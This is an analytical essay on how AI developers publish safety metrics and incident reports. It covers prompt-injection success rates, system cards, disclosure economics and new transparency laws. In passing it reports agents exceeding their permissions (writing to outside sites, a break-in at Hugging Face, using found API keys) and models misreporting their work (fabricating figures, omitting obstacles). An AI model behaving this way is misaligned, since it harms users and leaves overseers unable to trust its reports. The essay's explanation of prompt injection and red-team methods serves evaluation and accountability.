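# What AI developers' published safety metrics and failure reports reveal

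## What developers publish, and what accountability requires

Companies that build large AI models write and publish documents about the safety of their own models. These documents have many names, and "transparency report" here refers to all of them. They contain test results, descriptions of the protections around a model, arguments about how much danger remains, and sometimes accounts of things that went wrong. Some of this information is unflattering, such as how often attacks on a developer's models succeed and where a new model behaves worse than the one it replaces.

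In June 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its models, that Claude Opus 4 had an "attack prevention score" of 89% against prompt injection with safeguards and 71% without them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86% and 69%. Anthropic had released both models the month before.

Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are models that do things for a user, such as reading web pages, clicking buttons or running code. Agents constantly read text that their users did not write, and an attacker can hide an instruction in it, such as one to copy out the user's passwords. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. Developers train models to recognise these attacks and add separate systems, such as classifiers, that watch for them and block the input or halt the agent. Anthropic did both for Opus 4. The 71% presumably describes the trained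 model alone and the 89% the model with the added systems, although Anthropic credits the gain to "end-to-end defenses", which could include the training too.

A score of this kind is a defence rate, the share of attacks that fail. The attack success rate is the share that succeed, so the two add up to 100%. If Anthropic's score counts attacks, 89% stopped means 11% got through, compared with 29% without safeguards. Removing about three-fifths of successful attacks sounds more impressive than raising the defence rate by 18 points, and letting through roughly one attack in nine sounds less impressive, but all three describe the same result. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an average attack success rate, which fell from 54.0% to 0.2% between two models. That was for a different attack, one meant to extract a model's private reasoning, so the two companies' results are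 not comparable.

The conversion holds only if the score counts attacks, and Anthropic does not state on the hub what it counts. It might count single attempts, or test scenarios in which the attacker gets several tries and needs only one to work. The difference is large. If 11% of single attempts succeed, an attacker with ten independent tries gets through at least once about 69% of the time. Real tries are not independent, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect. Anthropic also does not state on the hub how many attacks it ran, who wrote them, or whether the attacker was static (replaying a fixed list of known attacks) or adaptive (changing its attacks in response to the model). It does not break the score down by surface, the setting in which the agent works, such as a browser or a coding tool, or name any outsider who checked the number. It refers readers to the Claude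 4 system card for complete results.

### The documents

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is a current example, with chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking skills, harmful requests, the model's safety as an agent, its alignment (whether it does what its developer and users intend) and its possible welfare, followed by some forty pages of capability benchmarks. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and credits outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, in the sections where they contributed. Unless the card specifies otherwise, the results are for the final model with safeguards on. That default is worth checking each time, because in Anthropic's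 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, the tests of the model's behavior as an agent left out the additional safeguards that customers get.

Developers now publish system cards at a fast pace. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and a single card covering both. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists three outside bodies that tested the underlying model before release. OpenAI followed on 17 November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a change log, a section on the company's internal use of its new models and an assessment against its own risk thresholds.

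The best available descriptions of Google's, Meta's and xAI's documents are a year older. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents of five developers and found large differences in scope and emphasis. Google's for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety evaluations. Meta's for Llama 4 covered environmental footprint, safeguards and fine-tuning, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, the risk that the same skill serves both harmless and harmful ends. Google and Meta have since released newer models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns the labs' cards into trading cards, includes Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* mentions two that are newer still, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Meta's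 Muse Ember.

Developers disclose unfavorable results in the cards as well as favorable ones. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 card that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated in those agent tests. thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's admission that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a summary of that model's card, reports that the model had become harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. In the same summary, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" but gives no number. Readers who want one have to check the full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which lists a section on prompt injections in its contents.

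Besides system cards, which each cover one model, Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how much danger all its models at the time of publication pose together, given the protections in place. It publishes these reports regularly but not with every model, and in each new card it explains whether the model changes the latest assessment, so a reader needs both documents. In the July Opus 5 card, Anthropic rated overall alignment risk as "very low". In the September Opus 5.5 card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", a step worse, and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the basis.

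In a safety framework, which comes before the results in a system card, a developer sets thresholds and commits to how it will assess its models and what it will do when one becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It divides dangerous capabilities into tiers; at the top tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it first adds protections that reduce the risk enough. It describes its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment", so the thresholds are less mechanical than the tiers suggest. OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently.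 It wrote the newer framework partly to satisfy laws in California and the European Union.

The documents so far concern planned work, whereas an incident report describes one event in which a model or safeguard failed, whether in training, testing or use. OpenAI had no regular system for these reports until September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company said it often waited until it could collect several cases or put them into a new model's system card. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September, came with six reports covering the previous six months. In one, a user asked a model for a source, and the model uploaded a file of its own to the internet so it could cite the file. Each report is to cover what happened, any harm, and how OpenAI discovered the problem.

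Any OpenAI employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour, and OpenAI's own staff then decide whether to disclose it. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Calculating a rate would also require the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Under the EU's code of practice, some incident reports go to the authorities and are not made public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

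The last type of publication is the hub, a web page where a company collects safety results and updates them over time. When OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, it said that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch", whereas the hub lets it share them "on an ongoing basis" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). Anthropic's hub summarizes its system cards for readers who will not open them. That helps explain why the 89% figure for Opus 4 came with so little detail about the method, but the figure is still hard to interpret.

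### From model cards to 200 pages

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model. Mamirov and colleagues still treat that proposal as the conceptual baseline. Large developers now publish much longer documents, called model cards or system cards. dave.engineer (2025), in *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, put Anthropic's November 2025 card at 150 pages. The April 2026 card for Opus 4.7 ran to 232 pages, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, and the contents list of the July 2026 card for Opus 5 reaches page 193. The terminology is still inconsistent. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13, then refers a few lines later to the "Opus 4.5 model card". A more consequential entry concerns an earlier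 commitment, which Anthropic had described as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models", to match its original promise. The correction narrows the commitment as described, and readers can see it only because Anthropic logged it.

### What accountability adds to publication

For a developer to be accountable, it must give an account of what it did and what happened, someone able to check that account must do so, and consequences must be possible if the account is false or the conduct poor. Publication provides the account. It can also make checking easier if the developer includes enough method for an outsider to repeat or dispute the result, but it does not ensure that anyone checks or that consequences follow from what they find.

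Mamirov and colleagues argue that developers' documentation is not checked well enough. They think documentation improves when somebody can credibly evaluate it, but users currently have no practical way to judge whether a card is complete or accurate, regulators lack tools that work at scale, and civil society groups catch only the most visible gaps. That seems right about most readers, since anyone can download a 200-page card but very few people have the time or background to find its weak points.

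Outside critics are better able to challenge a developer's conclusions when they have independent measurements to compare with the developer's own. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with most of Anthropic's risk judgments but rejects its decision that the new model stays below the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. thezvi bases this objection on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was already accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The match is imperfect, as thezvi concedes, because METR's estimate refers to a different internal model. Still, the dispute was possible only because METR had published a number to compare with Anthropic's. On biological weapons, where there was no such number, thezvi accepts Anthropic's conclusion but complains that the company never specified what score would have led to a different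 one.

Other checks need access that no reader has. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes about three weeks of tests that the organisation, which works on biological risks, ran on OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. OpenAI supplied several variants, including one with its biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio tried requests for help in evading screening and found that an early version of this variant rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request on that test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection and the other layer covered it. The process produced an account, a competent check and a repair, but it falls short of an independent audit because OpenAI granted the access and chose whether to make the repair.

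Consequences are the hardest of the three to find in the documents. A safety framework contains something like a consequence, since the developer promises to hold back models that are too dangerous, but the developer also decides which models those are. Outside pressure can have more effect. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's incident framework followed press reports that its agents had written to external websites in breach of safety controls, and questions about why the company had not disclosed this sooner.

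The Opus 4 figure came with less supporting information than any of these cases. To check the 89%, an outsider would have needed the set of attacks, the rule for judging whether an attack succeeded, and access to the model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic provided none of these on the hub, and it did not state a score below which it would have withheld the model.

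## Why a developer would publish its own failures

Anthropic published prompt injection scores for Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, before the American state laws that now require safety reports existed. Disclosing how often attackers get past its defences gives a company's competitors a talking point and its customers a reason to hesitate. Economists have explained this kind of voluntary disclosure since 1981 by arguing that customers notice when a seller keeps quiet and suspect the worst.

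### How buyers read silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of the argument in 1981. Both imagined a seller who knows how good a product is and buyers who do not. The seller can reveal the truth or withhold it, but cannot lie about it. Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers expect any withheld information to be unfavourable, so a seller with a mediocre product is better off admitting it.

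Suppose three developers have run the same attacks on their agents, and the attacks succeed 5%, 20% and 40% of the time. Buyers know the three rates but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every developer as average, with a failure rate of 21.7%. The 5% developer gains a lot by publishing. The 20% developer gains a little, since 20% is still better than 21.7%. Once both have published, buyers can work out that the third developer's rate is 40%. It gains nothing by staying silent and might as well publish too.

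With other numbers the process takes longer. If the middle developer's rate were 25%, the average would be 23.3%, so the developer would at first prefer to stay silent. But once the 5% developer has published, buyers assume 32.5% for the remaining two, and the middle developer gains by publishing its 25%. In a market with many sellers, this step repeats until only the worst has nothing to gain from publishing, a process economists call unravelling. On this account, a developer whose defences let through 11% of attacks would publish the figure if its customers would otherwise assume 25%.

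### Where the argument breaks down for AI

In this model, buyers can trust whatever a seller publishes. Readers of a system card mostly cannot check its figures, for the reasons discussed with the Opus 4 score. If the 40% developer could claim 5% without anyone finding out, readers would learn little from a published 5%, and the developer that had achieved it would gain little from publishing. Outside testers and legal penalties for false statements can partly solve this problem.

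The three developers in the example also ran the same attacks and counted successes in the same way, whereas real developers choose their own attacks and counting methods. Suppose the 5% figure is the share of single attempts that succeed (an attempt-level rate), and the 40% figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds (a scenario-level rate). If the attempts are independent, a 5% chance of success on each gives about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten. The developers with the best and worst figures could therefore have equally robust agents. The one that published the scenario-level rate would look eight times worse to any buyer who missed the difference, which gives it a reason to change its method or stop publishing.

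Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) analyzes what happens when a firm loses something by publishing. Suppose only the 5% developer has published, so buyers assume a 30% failure rate for each of the others. The 20% developer would lower its presumed rate by 10 points if it published. If that gain is worth less to it than what it would lose, it stays silent, and buyers can't tell it apart from the 40% developer. Safety tests cost money, but a large developer runs them anyway. It probably worries more about what the results reveal, since attackers could use a breakdown by surface to choose where to start.

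Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the assumption that buyers know the seller has the information. Suppose buyers think that half of all developers never ran the test and so have nothing to publish. Three-quarters of the silent developers then have no result, and buyers can only assume the average rate of 21.7% for them. The remaining quarter are hiding a 40% result. Buyers would therefore put a silent developer's rate at about 26%, so a developer with a 40% result does much better by staying silent than by publishing.

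Outsiders can often guess that results from routine safety tests exist. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have claimed that GPT-6 Astra improved against prompt injection without measuring it. But outsiders may not know to ask about failures that occur outside planned tests. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had found on a long-dormant German software wiki. OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites, and the company acknowledged the day after the report that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Before the report, the public had no reason to find OpenAI's silence suspicious.

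The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what good news is and has no other way to learn it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes two studies of markets where the top-rated sellers kept quiet. Luca and Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did so to stand out from the rest. A developer with a strong reputation might make the same choice. Its audience might also disagree about whether a result is good. A high score on a hacking test could attract a customer who wants a security tool and alarm a regulator. I expect this disagreement to matter more for tests of dangerous capabilities than for attack success rates, where nearly everyone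 prefers a lower number.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Even if all these conditions held, buyers would still have to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do so in a simple laboratory game. In such a game, a sender has private information, such as a number, and chooses whether to show it to a receiver, who then guesses the number. The receiver earns more when the guess is more accurate, and the sender earns more when it is higher. If the numbers run from 1 to 5, then by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning senders should show every number except 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they are shown nothing.

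The senders in the experiment disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected of each other. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how the sender thought receivers would react, and on average senders predicted this correctly. So senders withheld information because they expected receivers not to be sceptical enough, not because they misunderstood the game.

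The feedback condition seems important for AI because customers who buy from a developer that doesn't publish its failure rate rarely learn the true rate afterwards, so they have few chances to become more suspicious. But the people who read system cards closely include corporate security teams, rival researchers and regulators, who may be warier than the average participant in an experiment. Ordinary users are probably more like the receivers in the game, though they may not notice a missing figure at all.

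### The reasons developers give

Developers give reasons that have little to do with sales. When OpenAI launched its incident framework in September 2026, it argued that outsiders should be able to check the evidence behind choices about the future of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). On the framework page, OpenAI lists researchers, AI developers, policymakers and the general public as the intended readers of its earlier findings, and presents the new reports as a more regular way to inform them.

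The timing connects this reason to a policy dispute. Four days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed him. OpenAI said in its announcement that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed "for much longer". Beyond informing people, its accounts of misbehaving models therefore gave the company evidence for a position its leadership had already taken in public, though this doesn't make them less accurate.

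OpenAI's second, more practical reason is that examples of misalignment may help other developers identify problems they will meet when their own systems become as capable, as it explains in a passage quoted in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The examples may also reveal weaknesses in safeguards and let others investigate similar faults. Two features of the framework fit this aim. OpenAI says it will publish even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour, although a company interested only in its image would find it easier to wait. Khaleej Times also reports that an incident need not have harmed anyone or formed part of a pattern, so other developers can use early warnings about harmless failures.

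Anthropic's published company values include starting a "race to the top" on safety, in which developers compete to build the safest systems. Publishing safety results is one way to start such a race because, as in the unravelling argument, each developer that publishes makes its competitors' silence more conspicuous. But developers can't compete on safety results unless the results are comparable, and a developer that chooses its own test doesn't produce comparable results.

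### Motives that outsiders infer

A wish to shape regulation is the easiest of the other motives to support with evidence. OpenAI said it hoped its framework would be a first step toward industry standards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It planned to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and it was working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government. A company that brings a working system to those discussions has an advantage. That OpenAI published for this purpose is an inference, but recent state law suggests that the strategy can work. New York's legislators wrote that the major developers had already voluntarily made frontier AI frameworks an industry best practice. They then made frameworks compulsory and let developers meet the reporting duty with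 the system cards that many already published.

Developers may also publish their failures with investors in mind. Financial Express connects OpenAI's openness to its delayed stock market listing, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason. The connection is plausible, because a company about to sell shares has an interest in releasing bad news early and in its own words.

Customers who let an agent read their email or run their code need to know how often attacks on it succeed, and some presumably ask before signing a contract. Openness may also help companies recruit and keep researchers from a small pool, many of whom worry about safety. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, and other former AI employees then spoke publicly about their own departures. Both motives are inferred from the companies' circumstances, and it is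 hard to say how much either matters.

The last motive is fear of discovery. After the wiki incident, OpenAI could reasonably expect outsiders to find some of its failures whether or not it published them. It then had to choose between disclosing them first and explaining later why it had not. A company gains less by waiting when outsiders find failures more often. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI had drawn criticism for disclosing security incidents slowly, and that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

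### Reasons to publish less

A developer that wants to publish less can argue that details help attackers. An attacker who knows that a browser agent fails more often than a coding agent will target the browser agent, and one who can read the successful attacks can copy them. The usual reply is that a developer can publish the failure rate and keep the attacks private, but this makes the rate harder to check, because an outsider needs the attacks to repeat the test. A developer can partly solve this by sharing the attacks with a few trusted testers, or by waiting to publish them until it has fixed the weakness. It has a much weaker case for withholding how many attacks it ran or whether it counted attempts or scenarios, since neither fact would help an attacker much.

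A second worry is that readers will misread the figures. A developer that tests its models with harder attacks will report a higher failure rate, and one that monitors its agents more closely will find more incidents, but headlines rarely include that context. OpenAI warned that its six reports were not a guide to how often misalignment occurs. A developer can reduce the risk of misreading by also publishing its method and the denominator (the number of occasions on which a failure could have occurred). If it withholds the figure, readers are left with their own guesses, which may be no more accurate than a misread figure.

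Candour can also carry legal penalties. A detailed account of a failure may become evidence for an investigator or a plaintiff. The Next Web reported that California's attorney general was looking into the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software repository Hugging Face, after 15 states demanded that evidence be preserved. The new state laws also require a developer to follow its own safety framework. Breaches of precise commitments are easier to spot, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones. I think this is the most serious of the three objections, because it follows from the law and a developer cannot remove it by explaining its figures better. But concealment also does damage, as OpenAI found in September, and that limits the objection's force.

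### The charge of safetywashing

Critics use "safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing", for safety work or talk that improves a company's image more than its products. When applied to disclosure, the charge is that a developer admits small failures to look honest while keeping quiet about larger ones. A reader who sees forty pages of unflattering results may conclude that the company is hiding nothing, even though the company chose which results to include.

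OpenAI's September reports give the charge some support. None of the six cases had significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times, whereas outside researchers made the wiki incident public. OpenAI's staff also choose which cases to disclose. The company described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", ITPro reports.

There is also evidence that OpenAI does not publish only the failures that make it look harmless. It has published about the Hugging Face break-in, which was far more serious than any of the six cases. Some of the six are also unflattering, even though nobody came to harm. In one, a model looked for exposed API keys (credentials that give a program access to a service) and used them without authorisation. When it failed to find the earnings figures it was looking for, it made them up and presented them as real.

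Defenders of disclosure can also reply that motives don't matter much, because outsiders can use a true, checkable figure whether the company published it out of duty or for advertising. This seems right, but only for what the company published. A set of true statements can still mislead if the company selected them after seeing the results, so I would put more weight on when a developer decided to publish than on how embarrassing the result is. A developer can drop a test in a bad year without anyone noticing if it decides case by case what to publish, but not if it has committed in advance to report the same test for every model.

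By that standard both companies fall short, since OpenAI left a number out of its GPT-6 Astra summary and Anthropic left out the method behind its Opus 4 scores. A reader could assume, as Milgrom's buyers would, that a missing figure is bad, but only after noticing that it is missing, which is difficult in a 200-page document.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish some of this information. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every such developer to publish an SB 53 transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's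 release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), so a company that already publishes long cards may need to change little.

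The large developers must also publish the framework and follow it. It has to describe how the company sets its risk thresholds, applies protections, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased models and handles the risks of using its models internally, among other topics. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, which are not automatically public, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

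None of this requires a developer to publish an attack success rate for prompt injection. The duty to report results concerns catastrophic risk. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines this, in terms close to California's, as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also be involved in particular ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An agent that leaks one user's password falls far below this threshold. California's legislators encourage developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their reports but do not require it, so publishing figures like Anthropic's 89% remains voluntary.

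A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore usually know that something is missing, which partly meets the condition Dye identified. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and the developer is the first to judge what belongs in it.

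SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption while the bill was under discussion and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The exemption protects an honest developer whose test later turns out to be wrong, which should reduce the legal risk of candour. It also makes it harder to win a case against a careless developer. Because the prohibition is about catastrophic risk, a misleading prompt injection score would often fall outside it, although general laws against deceptive advertising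 might still apply.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text copies much of California's law almost word for word, including the contents of the report, the acceptance of system cards, the grounds for redaction and the good-faith exemption. New York requires somewhat more detail in the framework, and a developer can set its own schedule for reporting on internal use only if the new state office that will run the law agrees. That office can also consider further publication requirements, so the duties could grow without new legislation.

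The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Before the amendment, the limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A violation can be a missing report, a false statement or a failure to follow the company's own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The public embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably hurt them more than the fine. Both states separately require developers to report serious incidents to officials.

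In the European Union, the main report goes to the regulator. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. In it they describe the model, explain why they consider its risks acceptable, and document how they assessed and reduced those risks, including any outside evaluations. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can omit from it anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

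Fines under the AI Act can be much larger than the American ones. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million. Developers now write with both systems in mind, as OpenAI (2026) did in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it added that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. European officials can read the full model report and ask about its gaps, but a customer who wants to compare two agents still depends on what each developer chooses to publish.

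## What developers' own test figures show

Anthropic now publishes much more detailed prompt injection results than the two scores it gave for Claude Opus 4. VentureBeat reported that the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke the results down by surface, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Later cards have similar tables. Readers can use these breakdowns to work out how much the result depends on what the developer chose to count.

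### How Anthropic runs the tests

In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing. Each test consists of scenarios, which are simulated tasks for the agent, and the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts at each one.

The coding test uses Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves by learning which attacks work. Shade trained on 40 scenarios against earlier models. Anthropic then ran it against Opus 5 on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 attempts for each configuration of the model. The computer-use test, in which the agent operates a graphical desktop, also gives Shade 200 attempts per scenario but has only 14 scenarios, or 2,800 attempts.

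The browser test has 129 web environments with ten attempts at each, or 1,290 in all. The attacks come from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. A program in each environment checks whether an attack worked. Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the injected text. Otherwise, an agent that never opened the right page would score as if it had resisted the attack.

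Anthropic ran every test with and without safeguards. In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test they are "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic also tested most models with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. These are the results with extended thinking for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8:

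| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
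| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

These rates are useful for comparing models or safeguards under the same attack conditions, but they don't predict how often customers' agents will obey an attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts raise their chance of being caught.

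### One test, several headlines

How far attack success fell in the Opus 5 coding results depends on the measure. The share of successful attempts fell 92%, from 7.03% to 0.56%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker got through at least once fell only 43%, from 23 to 13. An attacker with 200 tries therefore still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

The attempt-level rate is the better guide to how many agents will follow an instruction hidden on a public web page, which may reach thousands of agents once each. If an attacker instead keeps targeting one company's agent until something works, the scenario-level rate matters more.

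The browser results for Opus 4.8 vary even more. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded with extended thinking and 17.8% without it. The figures by scenario were 63% and 47%. With auto mode on, 0.08% of attempts succeeded. The model's defence rate on this test could therefore accurately be given as 37%, counting scenarios with extended thinking and no safeguards, or as 99.92%, counting attempts with auto mode on.

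The scenario-level rate cannot be calculated from the attempt-level rate alone. In the test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios. If every attempt had a 31.5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.315)^10, or about 98%. That would be 126 scenarios.

The formula overshoots because scenarios differ in difficulty. About 406 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 81 scenarios, an average of about five successes in ten attempts for each. In the other 48 scenarios, all ten attempts failed. Every attempt at a scenario uses the same page and task, so an attacker who has failed several times has probably found a page where the model resists the attack, and further attempts add little to the chance of success.

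An average of 31.5% could therefore go with very different scenario-level rates. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, the attacker would succeed at least once in 98% of them. If the attacker always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the rest, the scenario-level rate would also be 31.5%. Readers can't tell where a model falls between these extremes unless the developer publishes both rates. Success probably varied between scenarios for Opus 4 too, so an attacker with ten tries had less than the 69% chance of success that independent tries would give.

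The gap between the formula's estimates and the measured rates grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives a fairly close 38% for ten attempts, but 99% for 100.

Opus 5's computer-use result is an extreme case, with all of the roughly 15 successful attacks in one of the 14 scenarios. If each of the 200 attempts per scenario had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. Knowing that the successes were concentrated is more useful to a security team than the average, because it suggests one specific weakness to repair.

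Scenario counts are also unreliable when there are few scenarios. With 14, a single lucky attempt can move the rate by seven percentage points. When Anthropic added probes to Opus 4.8, the attempt-level rate in computer use fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from seven to eight. In a footnote to the Opus 4.8 card, the company attributed the rise to one scenario that had gone from no successes in 200 attempts to one. At the usual 95% confidence level, Opus 5's result of one in 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 34%.

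### What a zero means

With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, with or without extended thinking. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The true rate can be above zero even when no attack succeeds in a sample. If attacks would succeed in a share r of all such scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes in n scenarios is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives an r close to 3 divided by n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 129 scenarios, r is about 2.3%, or one in 43. A higher true rate would be unlikely to produce no successes, but any lower rate remains plausible.

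Using the 1,290 attempts instead would lower the limit to 0.23%. But the rule assumes independent observations, and the Opus 4.8 results show that ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. The runs with and without extended thinking can't count as 258 scenarios either, because both used the same 129.

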